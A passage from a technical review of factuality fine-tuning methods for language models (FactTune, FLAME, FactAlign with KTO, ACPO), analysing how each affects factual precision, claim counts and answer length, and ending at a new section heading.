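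| Claims the internal filter accepts | 12.7 | 65.9% | 11.9% |

Random trimming gave about a third of the precision gain of the two real filters. Some of that gain may come from refusals, because the training data contained a refusal for each prompt that had no claims left. The better filters also reduced the number of true claims per biography from roughly 25 to about 8.

Tian and colleagues did not test how much of the improvement came from brevity, which they could have done by training on pairs with equal claim counts or on pairs that always preferred the shorter answer. FactTune-FS may have avoided a loss because the biographies were single paragraphs about well-known people. If a long paragraph is hardly less accurate than a short one, the model learns little about length from precision-ranked pairs.

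Two features of the design also make FactTune-FS and FactTune-MC hard to compare. First, FActScore was used both to choose the training pairs for FactTune-FS and to count the claims in the evaluation. This could favour FactTune-FS if the model learned to write claims that FActScore tends to accept. Second, all the confidence scores came from Llama-1, so FactTune-MC used another model's confidence when training Llama-2. This may be why its precision for Llama-2 is so far below that of FactTune-FS.

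### Results from other groups

Other researchers have since rerun FactTune. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used FActScore to choose pairs of biographies written by Llama-2. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied FactTune to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting model on general questions like those in its training data and on biographies, which were not in that data. Both papers counted claims with FActScore.

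| Test | S before | S after | U before | U after | T before | T after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, biographies | 13.4 | 15.4 | 21.8 | 20.7 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Gu and colleagues, biographies | 16.83 | 15.93 | 31.57 | 23.97 | 48.40 | 39.90 |
| Gu and colleagues, general questions | 5.95 | 7.45 | 21.29 | 23.08 | 27.24 | 30.53 |

Precision rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all three tests. As in the original, FactTune-FS largely kept its true claims in the reruns. But false claims fell much less than in the original, and on general questions the model made more of them than before. Its precision on those questions improved because it wrote more, which is the opposite of the expected bias.

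Gu and colleagues propose Mask-DPO, which changes the training step so that the model learns only from the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. On biographies, it reached a precision of 39.4%, compared with 38.0% for FactTune, but made only 12.16 true claims, compared with 16.83 for the untrained model. A model can therefore lose more than a quarter of its true claims even when training singles out the sentences with errors.

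There is less independent evidence on FactTune-MC. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) reran it on biographies and noted a discrepancy with the original results. The 2026 reproduction by Amatya and colleagues included neither version of FactTune among its five methods.

### Style changes and the human check

Claim counts cannot show whether the remaining claims are useful. Tian and colleagues report several other observations, but none of them measures informativeness directly.

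The preprint describes the sentences of both trained models as simpler, more direct and less like storytelling. GPT-4 judged FactTune-FS less conversational than SFT in 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 comparisons and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 comparisons. A plainer tone could make an answer shorter without removing any facts. In the ICLR version, GPT-4 judged fluency instead, and found FactTune-MC more fluent than SFT in 75% of 100 samples, but FactTune-FS in only 33%. FactTune-FS kept more true claims than FactTune-MC despite being rated less fluent, so a fluency rating is a poor guide to how much information an answer contains.

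Both versions of the paper describe the trained model's answers as "somewhat terser" and print examples. In a biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig, the SFT model gives a detailed but wrong account of her start in film in 2006. The FactTune-FS model writes that Gerwig "started acting at a young age", which is safer but less informative. It also lists the same two films twice, and a verifier could count them as correct each time. In the preprint's example about the businessman Mukesh Ambani, FactTune-FS stays specific. The SFT model wrongly gives Mumbai as the birthplace, while FactTune-FS gives the correct city, Aden, and a full date of birth. Two examples are too few to show which pattern is more common.

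For the human check, paid evaluators counted the facts and errors in 25 answers per model. They received the title of the relevant Wikipedia article with each answer.

| Llama-1 answers | Judge | SFT | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Humans | 58.2% | 84.6% |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Medical | Humans | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% |

The agreement on large gains makes it unlikely that FactTune-FS merely learned to exploit the verifier. But the paper reports only the share of facts that were correct, not the total number of facts, which the evaluators also counted. An answer with four correct facts out of five would score the same as one with twenty out of twenty-five. A further check with GPT-4 is similarly limited because it counted only errors, which a model can reduce by making fewer claims.

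## FLAME: factuality pairs in the training of a general assistant

FactTune trained models for biographies and medical questions, where accuracy was the main goal. A general assistant also has to explain, advise and write stories, so developers usually train it on pairs ranked by helpfulness. Lin and colleagues found that this training leads models to write longer answers with more false claims. Their method, FLAME ("factuality-aware alignment"), combines helpfulness pairs with precision-ranked pairs.

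### Two sets of pairs

The starting point is Llama-2 70B. Lin and colleagues first trained it with SFT on 3,200 prompts and human answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They added 1,630 examples of graded answers so that the model could also act as a judge. They then built the DPO pairs as follows:

1. Llama-2-Chat wrote about 20,000 new prompts, and the SFT model wrote four answers to each.
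2. The SFT model graded every answer three times on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is the answer's helpfulness score.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest helpfulness scores formed a *helpfulness pair*. Without ties, this gave 18,454 pairs.
4. The SFT model picked out the prompts that call for facts. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, but a request for a story about a pig on the moon does not.
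5. For these fact-seeking prompts, a verifier measured the factual precision of the same four answers against Wikipedia. The most and least precise answers formed a *factuality pair*, but only if their helpfulness scores differed by no more than 0.5. This gave 3,315 pairs.

Training drew evenly from the two sets. If that means half the draws came from each, the model was trained on each factuality pair about five times and on the average helpfulness pair less than once.

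All the answers came from the model itself, because a pilot study with biographies by Llama-2 7B had shown that training on answers from a better-informed writer could make a model less precise. In one version of the pilot, the model wrote the chosen biographies with Wikipedia passages to consult and the rejected ones from memory. The chosen biographies were more precise, at 55.4% against 39.1%. But DPO on these pairs lowered the trained model's precision from 35.7% to 23.5%, apparently because it learned to write as if it had the passages. False claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography, while true claims fell from 13.5 to 12.7.

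### The helpfulness filter

The 0.5 limit is the part of FLAME that most directly counters the bias toward short answers. The grading instructions give one point for some relevant information, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for a useful answer to its basic elements. The fourth point requires a direct, comprehensive answer, and the fifth requires expert knowledge. An answer that leaves out most of the subject should therefore get a low grade even if every claim in it is true.

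Suppose one answer about the history of coffee makes a single true claim, that coffee probably originated in Ethiopia. Another makes twelve claims about its spread to Yemen and Europe, nine of them supported. The first answer has the higher precision, 1.0 against 0.75. But if the judge gives the answers average grades of 2 and 4, the filter discards the pair, so the model isn't trained on it to prefer the one-line answer.

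The limit is stricter than it looks because an average of three whole-number grades can only change in steps of a third. The two averages must therefore be equal or a third apart, so the sums of the three grades can differ by at most one point.

The filter probably removed nearly half of the candidate pairs. The filtered set has 52% as many pairs as the 6,340 that Lin and colleagues obtained in a later test without the filter. Those 6,340 pairs equal 32% of 20,000 prompts. Fact-seeking prompts also made up 32% of the Open Assistant data, so the later test probably produced one pair for almost every fact-seeking prompt.

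It has several weaknesses as a safeguard for detail:

- It compares grades, not claims. Answers with fifteen and twenty true claims could easily get the same grade.
- The judge doesn't check facts, so it may give credit for details that are false.
- The filter works in both directions. It also discards pairs in which the more precise answer is much more helpful, although these would teach the model both things at once.

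The precision labels are noisy too. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors the verifier found, the correlation with human rankings was only 0.34. They did not report a run with the same factuality pairs but no filter, so the filter's effect on detail is unknown.

### Factuality pairs alone and in combination

FLAME compares three DPO runs that start from the same SFT model, one trained on helpfulness pairs, one on factuality pairs and one on both. It tests them on 183 biographies, 241 fact-seeking prompts from the Alpaca Eval benchmark ("Alpaca Fact") and 141 knowledge questions from FAVA. Lengths appear to be in characters.

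| Test | Training | S | U | T | Precision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 44.7% | 1,221 |
| | Helpfulness pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 42.3% | 1,494 |
| | Factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 43.7 | 47.1% | 1,166 |
| | Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 54.0 | 44.9% | 1,395 |
| Alpaca Fact | SFT | 16.7 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 38.6% | 969 |
| | Helpfulness pairs | 22.9 | 34.6 | 57.5 | 41.6% | 1,586 |
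| | Factuality pairs | 17.5 | 19.0 | 36.5 | 48.2% | 1,192 |
| | Both | 23.1 | 28.7 | 51.8 | 45.0% | 1,528 |
| FAVA | SFT | 21.2 | 25.8 | 47.0 | 54.4% | 912 |
| | Helpfulness pairs | 28.1 | 26.8 | 54.9 | 52.9% | 1,540 |
| | Factuality pairs | 20.0 | 15.9 | 35.9 | 57.9% | 1,104 |
| | Both | 27.1 | 23.3 | 50.4 | 56.4% | 1,422 |

Training on helpfulness pairs made answers longer on every test and added 3.5 to 7 true claims per answer. It also added false claims, especially to biographies. Precision still rose on Alpaca Fact, so longer answers were not always less precise.

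#### The choice of baseline

The model trained with factuality pairs wrote slightly shorter biographies than the SFT model (1,166 characters, down from 1,221), but its answers on the other two tests were more than 20% longer. The number of true claims changed by about one per answer, while the number of false claims fell by 3 in biographies and by 10 on the other two tests.

The model trained on factuality pairs gave answers 22% to 28% shorter than those of the model trained on helpfulness pairs, with 20% to 29% fewer true claims and 32% to 45% fewer false ones. The SFT model is the right baseline for isolating the effect of the factuality pairs, because training on them started from that model. But a developer who would otherwise release the helpfulness-trained model would see a clear loss of detail.

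Length is also a poor guide to claim count here. On Alpaca Fact and FAVA, the factuality-only model wrote longer answers than SFT but made 20% to 24% fewer claims. Repetition may explain part of this, because a verifier could count each repetition as another claim. When asked for actors who started on Broadway, for example, the SFT model listed bare names and then repeated a few of them until it reached the length limit. The models that wrote longer answers sometimes reached the limit too, so their average lengths may be understated.

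GPT-4 Turbo judged helpfulness by comparing answers to the 805 prompts in Alpaca Eval. The win rate against the helpfulness-only model was 27.1% for SFT and 40.8% for the factuality-only model. Factuality pairs therefore made the assistant more helpful than SFT did, but much less helpful than helpfulness pairs did. The filter may have contributed to this improvement. Longer answers may have contributed too, since the average length on this benchmark grew from 897 to 1,160 characters.

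#### The combined run

The model trained on both sets of pairs had a win rate of 51.7%, so the judge found it about as helpful as the helpfulness-only model. On every test, its number of true claims per answer was within one of that model's. False claims fell by 3.5 to 5.9 per answer. Answers to factual questions became 4% to 8% shorter, while the average length on Alpaca Eval barely changed.

The full FLAME recipe also changes the SFT stage. For each of the 1,013 fact-seeking prompts in the Open Assistant data, it replaces the human answers with ten written by the pretrained model, to avoid teaching the model to state facts it doesn't know. The next table shows the effect of adding the factuality pairs to the helpfulness pairs when training starts from this factuality-aware SFT model.

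| Test | Pairs | S | U | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Helpfulness | 24.0 | 28.7 | 46.3% |
| | Both (FLAME) | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |
| Alpaca Fact | Helpfulness | 21.6 | 28.8 | 43.9% |
| | Both (FLAME) | 24.1 | 25.5 | 48.7% |
| FAVA | Helpfulness | 25.4 | 22.0 | 55.0% |
| | Both (FLAME) | 29.0 | 22.2 | 58.9% |

In this run, the factuality pairs raised precision mostly by adding true claims, while in the earlier combined run they mainly removed false ones. Differences of one or two claims could be due to chance, but neither run shows a large loss of detail.

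FLAME improved biography precision by 5.6 points over ordinary SFT followed by helpfulness pairs. The change to SFT accounts for 4.0 of those points and the factuality pairs for 1.6. FLAME's win rate was 51.2%, though Amatya and colleagues got 37.7% when they rebuilt it.

#### Reporting precision without the length penalty

All these precision figures leave out FActScore's penalty for answers with fewer than ten claims. Lin and colleagues assumed that the helpfulness test would already account for answers with too little detail. But that test uses different prompts from the biographies, and some very thin answers could go unnoticed in an average over 805 prompts. The omission probably matters little, because every model in the first table averages at least 35 claims per answer.

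### Other ways to choose the pairs

Lin and colleagues tested two alternatives to pairing the most and least precise answers. The first compared all six pairs among the four answers and kept those that differed in precision by at least 0.2, with the same helpfulness filter.

The second approach ranked answers by helpfulness plus five times precision, so one point of helpfulness counts as much as 0.2 of precision. A more helpful answer can therefore win despite being less precise. For example, an answer with a helpfulness of 4 and a precision of 0.55 scores 6.75, which beats an answer with 3 and 0.70, at 6.5. The filter would discard this pair.

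| Factuality pairs | Number | Win rate | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least precise | 3,315 | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| All pairs with a margin of at least 0.2 | 5,126 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Highest against lowest weighted sum | 6,340 | 50.1% | 45.1% |

All three runs also used the helpfulness pairs. Precision differs by only 0.2 points, and chance could explain the 1.6-point difference in win rate. Lin and colleagues do not give claim counts for the two alternatives, so they may still differ in how much detail they include.

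The choice of prompts mattered more. When the factuality pairs came from all prompts instead of only fact-seeking ones, biography precision rose to 46.8%, but the win rate fell, also to 46.8%. True claims per biography fell from 23.7 to 21.7, and false ones from 30.3 to 25.3.

Lin and colleagues also tried to make the precision score fairer by checking only sentences that contain facts, since the verifier can mark a phrase such as "Of course." as false. This change raised the number of true claims per biography to 25.5, but it also raised the number of false claims to 36.8, and precision fell to 42.9%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the model often misjudged which sentences needed checking.

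### When a shorter answer is right

A drop in claims can be an improvement. If a model knows only three things about a person, an answer with three claims is better than one with thirty guesses. Lin and colleagues make this case with biographies of Marianne McAndrew, an American actress known for the 1969 film *Hello, Dolly!*. They observe that the helpfulness-trained model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME gave less detail about a person the model probably knew little about.

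The printed biographies only partly support this. The helpfulness-trained model's biography names two husbands, both wrong, while FLAME's mentions two marriages without naming the husbands. But FLAME's biography is only about 10% shorter, at roughly 180 words. It still lists three films from before McAndrew's first credited role and wrongly reports McAndrew's death, giving an exact date in 2006.

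*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example. It compares two answers to the question "Who is Edith Wilson?" One calls Wilson the wife of Lyndon Johnson and adds an invented earlier career as a seamstress. The other says only that she was a former first lady of the United States. The short answer is plainly better, but FActScore's length penalty would reduce its score almost to zero.

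#### What models do with unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues argue that a model learns a default response to questions largely outside its knowledge. During training, it cannot connect such questions to the right answers, but it can still reduce its loss by copying the general type of answer that goes with them. If those answers are detailed, it learns to produce detail whether or not it has the knowledge to support it. This would also explain why Lin and colleagues' pilot study failed, as the chosen biographies contained facts outside the model's knowledge.

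They tested the idea with short trivia questions and Llama-2 7B. One model learned to answer "I don't know" to the training questions that the pretrained model usually got wrong. Another learned to give this reply to the same number of randomly chosen questions. The first model declined to answer more often as new questions became less familiar, while the second declined equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

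For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. Adding a claim that is true with probability q changes the expected reward by

$$
2q - 3(1 - q) = 5q - 3
$$

which is positive only when q is above 0.6. This is stricter than S − U, where the threshold is 0.5. As with S − U, the rest of the answer makes no difference. In the earlier example with five central facts and fifteen minor ones, the minor facts have exactly a 0.6 chance of being true, so the short and long answers would tie.

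FActScore was too slow to run during training, so a separate reward model predicted these scores. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers gave too much credit to claims about unfamiliar subjects. One trained on Llama-2 7B's own answers was more cautious. The share of true claims was:

| Task | SFT | Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | Reward model trained on Llama-2's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
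| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

At every level of familiarity, the language model trained with the cautious reward model made, on average, at least as many true claims as after SFT and fewer false ones.

Individual answers could still lose correct details. For the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model correctly named the stars, Lillian Gish and Bette Davis, but also invented some details. The model trained with the cautious reward wrote only that the story is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

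#### Telling restraint from lost information

Justified restraint should mostly affect answers about subjects the model doesn't know. Answers about familiar subjects should keep their true claims, as they did in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Lin and colleagues chose test subjects with a wide range of fame but report only averages and one example each of a rarely and a frequently mentioned person. A loss of true claims about famous people could therefore go unnoticed.

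On average, the combined run from ordinary SFT made 3.9 more true claims per biography than the factuality-only run, but also 6.4 more false ones, so only 38% of the net increase in claims was true. The figure was 37% on Alpaca Fact and 49% on FAVA. Leaving out claims this unreliable looks reasonable under S − U or Kang and colleagues' reward.

The full FLAME model made 6 to 9 more true claims per answer than the factuality-only model, with slightly higher precision on all three tests. Both started from the same pretrained Llama-2 70B, so the pretrained model had more knowledge than the factuality-only model's shorter answers showed. At least some of the detail missing from those answers was probably accurate information.

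A more direct test would be to ask the new model several times about each true claim that disappeared after training, much as FactTune-MC does to measure confidence. If the model consistently answers correctly, it still has the information but has stopped including it. If its answers vary, leaving the claim out was probably justified. Neither paper reports such a test, which would be especially useful for subjects the model has only partly learned. Kang and colleagues say their account does not yet explain these cases well.

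## FactAlign and ACPO: scores that credit true claims as well as penalising false ones

FLAME kept precision as its factuality score and relied on a helpfulness filter to preserve detail. Another option is to change the score to credit each true claim an answer adds. FactAlign does this with F1@K. ACPO counts the sentences that other samples repeat and subtracts the number that they don't.

### FactAlign's labels

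*FactAlign* labels single answers instead of ranking pairs. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75 and as bad otherwise.

This bar rules out short answers, because even a fully supported answer needs more than 60 claims to pass. An answer with 50 claims, all supported, has an F1@100 of 0.67 and counts as bad. An answer with 120 claims, 85 of them supported, scores 0.77 and counts as good, despite a precision of only 0.71. No answer can pass with a precision of 0.6 or less. For an answer right at the bar, an extra claim raises the expected score if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being true.

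FactAlign also labels each sentence, and counts it as good only if the verifier supports every claim in it, however many claims it contains. The sentence label therefore depends only on precision, unlike the whole-answer label, which rewards detail.

The training prompts cover the 38 topics of LongFact. For each of the three training rounds, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 30 new prompts per topic, and the latest version of the model being trained answered them. The verifier used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Wikipedia. The researchers mixed the resulting examples with UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers ranked for general quality.

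### Training on labels instead of pairs

DPO needs a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Sentences are hard to pair this way because each one follows different text. FactAlign instead uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

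For an answer y to a prompt x, let

$$
r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}
$$

This is the same logarithm as in DPO, and it measures how far training has raised the answer's probability. With the default weights, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ 1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}
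$$

The reference point z₀ takes the place of DPO's rejected answer. It is the average of r over answers the current model would write. Sampling those answers during training would be slow, so the software roughly estimates z₀ by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt.

Suppose training makes a good biography about 150 times more likely, so that r is 5. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If z₀ has also risen to 5, the loss stays at 0.5. The model therefore lowers the loss only by raising the probability of good answers more than that of its typical answer.

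A model trained with KTO can still learn a length bias. Favouring any feature that is more common in answers labelled good than in those labelled bad can lower the loss, and under F1@100 a high claim count is one such feature. The labels also depend on how much the model knows about the prompt's subject. If it knows little, all its answers may fall below the fixed threshold, whereas ranking the answers to each prompt would still identify a best one.

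The KTO loss itself doesn't seem to favour long answers. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models without SFT first, DPO made answers much longer, while KTO left the average length roughly unchanged. They also found that KTO still worked after they discarded 90% of the good examples, as long as they gave the rest more weight. FactAlign did not need this reweighting, because a threshold of 0.75 produced about as many good answers as bad ones. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 both gave a lower F1@100 after one round of training.

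### More claims at higher precision

The researchers tested three small models: Google's Gemma 2B, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and Meta's Llama-3 8B. Gemma went through SFT first, while the other two were already chat models. S and U in the table are approximate because they come from multiplying the average number of claims by the average precision.

| Test | Model | Training | T | S | U | Precision |
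|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Gemma | Before | 66.8 | 51.7 | 15.1 | 77.4% |
| | | FactAlign | 135.1 | 107.5 | 27.6 | 79.6% |
| | Phi-3 | Before | 81.5 | 60.6 | 20.9 | 74.4% |
| | | FactAlign | 106.7 | 83.5 | 23.2 | 78.3% |
| | Llama-3 | Before | 121.5 | 87.3 | 34.2 | 71.9% |
| | | FactAlign | 132.6 | 104.0 | 28.6 | 78.5% |
| Biographies | Gemma | Before | 27.4 | 15.6 | 11.8 | 57.0% |
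| | | FactAlign | 51.7 | 30.9 | 20.8 | 59.8% |
| | Phi-3 | Before | 36.7 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 58.3% |
| | | FactAlign | 49.6 | 30.4 | 19.2 | 61.2% |
| | Llama-3 | Before | 50.6 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 55.0% |
| | | FactAlign | 55.7 | 35.0 | 20.7 | 62.8% |

The number of true claims rose in all six comparisons, and precision rose too. Gemma also made many more false claims than before, but they were a slightly smaller share of the total. In its biographies, about 63% of the additional claims were true.

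On LongFact, Gemma started with far fewer than 100 true claims and improved mostly by adding more. Llama-3 started with 87, added fewer than Gemma, and gained more in precision. Both ended slightly above 100. This pattern fits F1@100, in which recall stops rising at 100 true claims.

LongFact favours the method somewhat, because F1@100 was both the training label and the main test score, and the test prompts ask for as many details as possible. The biographies are a better check because they were not part of the factuality training. Another check used factuality data from only half of the 38 topics. F1@100 on the other half was 72.2, compared with 68.2 for general preference data alone and 61.4 for SFT. Amatya and colleagues later found that the released Llama-3 version made more supported claims than its base model with about the same total number of claims, though their own retraining without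 the general data failed.

### Whether the sentence labels reward saying less

A label that depends only on precision could bring the original bias back at the sentence level. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, a sentence with one claim is good 90% of the time, but a sentence with four claims is good only 66% of the time. The labels therefore favour simple sentences. They may also favour stopping early, because when training lowers the probability of a false sentence, some of that probability can shift to ending the answer, as well as to a correct sentence or a vaguer one.

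The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, allow a rough test. They report F1@100 and precision but not claim counts. As long as S is below 100, however, the two scores imply a value for it:

$$
S \approx 100 \cdot \frac{F_1 P}{2P - F_1}
$$

For models with published counts, this estimate is within about three true claims. The table applies it to Gemma after one round of training.

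| Training | F1@100 | Precision | S | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.7 | 77.4% | 52 | 15 |
| General preference data | 68.9 | 69.9% | 68 | 29 |
| General data and whole-answer labels | 73.1 | 73.3% | 73 | 27 |
| General data and both kinds of label | 77.1 | 78.4% | 76 | 21 |
| Both kinds of label, no general data | 61.3 | 65.7% | 57 | 30 |

Adding the sentence labels removed about six false claims per answer without reducing the number of true ones. So there is no sign that they brought the bias back, at least when the whole-answer labels counteracted it. The researchers did not test sentence labels on their own.

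The table also suggests that F1@100 accounts for only part of the extra detail. General preference data alone added about 16 true claims, two thirds of the gain after one round, but it also nearly doubled the number of false ones. Without the general data, the model often repeated itself. The two further rounds of training brought the total to 107.5 true claims.

A separate experiment varied how many whole-answer labels depended on precision and how many on recall. The model trained only on precision labels had the highest precision, and the one trained only on recall labels had the highest recall. The choice of score therefore shifts the model along the trade-off between precision and recall, as the bias argument predicts.

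None of these counts measures vagueness or repetition. The paper prints the trained Gemma model's answer about the Hague Conventions, a group of international treaties. The answer says three times that conventions have been used in "a number of different situations" and mentions the conflict in Bosnia twice. It also lists a 1998 convention on the rights of "Visigothic Migrants", which doesn't exist. The paper reports 65 claims and an F1@100 of 78.9 for this answer, which is possible only if the verifier accepted nearly all the claims. The SFT model's answer had 67 claims and scored 63.4. It was more specific about dates and events, but often got them wrong.

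### ACPO: agreement in place of a verifier

ACPO replaces the verifier with agreement between samples, on the theory that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it invents. In the ACPO paper, Chen and colleagues build the pairs as follows:

1. The model writes 30 answers to each prompt.
2. Software splits the answers into sentences and treats each sentence as one fact.
3. A small language model turns every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar meanings.
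4. A sentence scores +1 if its group contains at least two sentences, and −1 if it is alone.
5. The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen answer and the one with the lowest total the rejected answer. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

In one of their examples, about the diamond company De Beers, the rejected answer describes a rival called Cut Stone, which the model made up. Few other samples are likely to mention Cut Stone, so the sentence about it would probably score −1. The chosen answer includes better-known facts, such as that Cecil Rhodes founded the company in 1888.

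#### What carries over to verified pairs

ACPO's score has the same form as S − U, with "repeated" in place of "supported" and sentences in place of claims. It therefore encourages longer or shorter answers in the same way as a verified S − U would. ACPO's results also show how DPO responds to length differences between chosen and rejected answers, whatever causes them.

The labels themselves do not transfer, because they measure agreement between samples rather than truth. A mistake that the model makes consistently scores +1, and a true detail that appears in only one sample scores −1. A sentence with six claims also counts as much as a sentence with one. In the method's second round of training, Phi-3's answers became more consistent with one another, but the precision of its biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%.

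The clustering step comes from *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra, 2024). Without any training, the method samples 50 answers, keeps the larger groups of similar sentences, and has the model combine them into a new answer. For comparison, the paper also tests keeping the groups that Wikipedia supports, whatever their size. With ChatGPT on ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, the Wikipedia check kept 57 groups per question and selecting by size kept 17. But the final answers covered similar shares of the points in the reference answers, 22.2% with the Wikipedia check and 21.4% with selection by size.

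Agreement discarded many statements that a verifier would have accepted, although part of the difference depends on how large a group had to be. Most of the discarded statements apparently added little that was in the reference answers. When Thirukovalluru and colleagues used the two filters to trim a single Llama-2 answer to each ambiguous factual question, agreement shortened the answers by 38% and the Wikipedia check by 31%. With either filter, the trimmed answers still contained about 28% of the expected short answers. Answers can therefore be cut substantially without losing the requested information, at least when the questions have a known set of answers.

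### Which answers ACPO chose

ACPO's chosen answers for Phi-3 were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 307 against 327 (apparently in words). For Llama-3, the chosen answers were longer, at 478 against 457.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to calibration, by which they mean how consistently a model answers. Phi-3 produced three unrepeated groups for every repeated one, compared with 1.8 for Llama-3. More of Phi-3's sentences therefore lose a point, and a short answer avoids those penalties.

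This is plausible but incomplete. According to the paper's dataset statistics, Phi-3's answers to a question formed 245 groups in total, and each answer contributed to 14 of them. With the ratio above, this implies that about 56% of an average answer's groups were repeated, compared with about 73% for Llama-3. So even Phi-3's average sentence was slightly more likely than not to score +1. Short answers would win only if the additional sentences in long answers were less consistent than average, as they would be if the model had run out of high-confidence facts. The researchers did not measure consistency by position, and two models are too few to establish a general rule.

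### How claim counts moved after training

The next table compares ACPO with the untrained models and FactAlign, all using greedy decoding. The precision and claim counts come from FActScore, and S and U are again approximate.

| Model and test | Training | T | S | U | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, LongFact | None | 121.6 | 96.7 | 24.9 | 79.5% |
| | FactAlign | 118.2 | 98.2 | 20.0 | 83.1% |
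| | ACPO | 143.8 | 118.1 | 25.7 | 82.1% |
| Llama-3, biographies | None | 61.1 | 33.8 | 27.3 | 55.3% |
| | FactAlign | 58.1 | 33.5 | 24.6 | 57.6% |
| | ACPO | 68.0 | 39.4 | 28.6 | 58.0% |
| Phi-3, LongFact | None | 91.1 | 72.7 | 18.4 | 79.8% |
| | FactAlign | 112.2 | 92.7 | 19.5 | 82.6% |
| | ACPO | 70.7 | 59.8 | 10.9 | 84.6% |
| Phi-3, biographies | None | 85.3 | 36.6 | 48.7 | 42.9% |
| | FactAlign | 97.3 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 48.4% |
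| | ACPO | 67.1 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 51.8% |

After ACPO, each model's claim count changed in the same direction as the length difference in its training pairs. Llama-3, whose chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones, made 11% to 18% more claims, while Phi-3, whose chosen answers were shorter, made 21% to 22% fewer. These changes are several times larger than the length differences within the pairs, which were about 5% and 6%. Training on each pair 25 times may have amplified those small differences.

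For Phi-3, true claims made up only about a tenth of the net reduction in claims in biographies, but almost two thirds on LongFact. ACPO had the highest precision on LongFact, but FactAlign's answers contained over 50% more true claims than ACPO's.

A stricter definition of agreement made Phi-3's biographies even shorter. When a group had to contain three sentences instead of two, the average fell from 67.1 claims to 48.7. Precision also slipped to 50.4%, so the average biography had about ten fewer true claims.

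### Balancing the lengths

To test whether length was driving the results, the researchers first built a version with more varied pairs, matching each of the five highest-scoring answers with each of the five lowest-scoring ones, for 25 pairs per prompt. They then replaced one or two of the five rejected answers with others picked for their length.

The paper describes this step inconsistently. One sentence says the researchers shortened the rejected answers for Phi-3 and lengthened them for Llama-3, and another says the reverse. The measured lengths match the first description.

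| Model | Rejected answers replaced | Rejected length | LongFact T | LongFact S | LongFact precision | Biography T | Biography S | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (chosen length 466) | None | 449 | 150.6 | 119.9 | 79.6% | 83.2 | 47.7 | 57.3% |
| | One | 461 | 140.2 | 112.4 | 80.2% | 73.9 | 43.0 | 58.2% |
| | Two | 468 | 127.8 | 104.0 | 81.4% | 68.0 | 40.6 | 59.7% |
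| Phi-3 (chosen length 287) | None | 295 | 72.5 | 61.7 | 85.1% | 64.3 | 31.8 | 49.4% |
| | One | 285 | 75.6 | 64.6 | 85.4% | 65.4 | 33.0 | 50.5% |
| | Two | 279 | 75.2 | 63.8 | 84.9% | 67.1 | 34.0 | 50.6% |

One version of the ACPO paper states that balancing increases the number of claims, while another calls the overall effect inconclusive. The number rose slightly for Phi-3, but for Llama-3 with two replacements it fell by 15% on LongFact and 18% in biographies. Llama-3's LongFact answers also contained fewer claims than under the original one-pair version of ACPO (127.8 against 143.8).

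This is what we would expect if length influences training, because balancing removed a bias toward long answers for Llama-3 and toward short answers for Phi-3. Balancing raised Llama-3's precision by about two points but reduced its true claims by 13% to 15%. For Phi-3, it added about two true claims per answer with little change in precision.

However, most of the change in claim counts remained after the average lengths matched. With one replacement, Phi-3's chosen and rejected answers were almost the same length, yet the trained model still made 17% fewer claims than the untrained one on LongFact and 23% fewer in biographies. Llama-3 with one replacement still made 15% more claims on LongFact and 21% more in biographies.

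The balancing was crude, which limits this conclusion. It equalised the average length over all pairs, so individual pairs could still differ greatly in length. The replacements also had higher agreement scores than the answers they replaced, which weakened the contrast ACPO is meant to teach. The researchers measured the length of the training answers but not the number of claims in them.

### Always preferring the shortest answer

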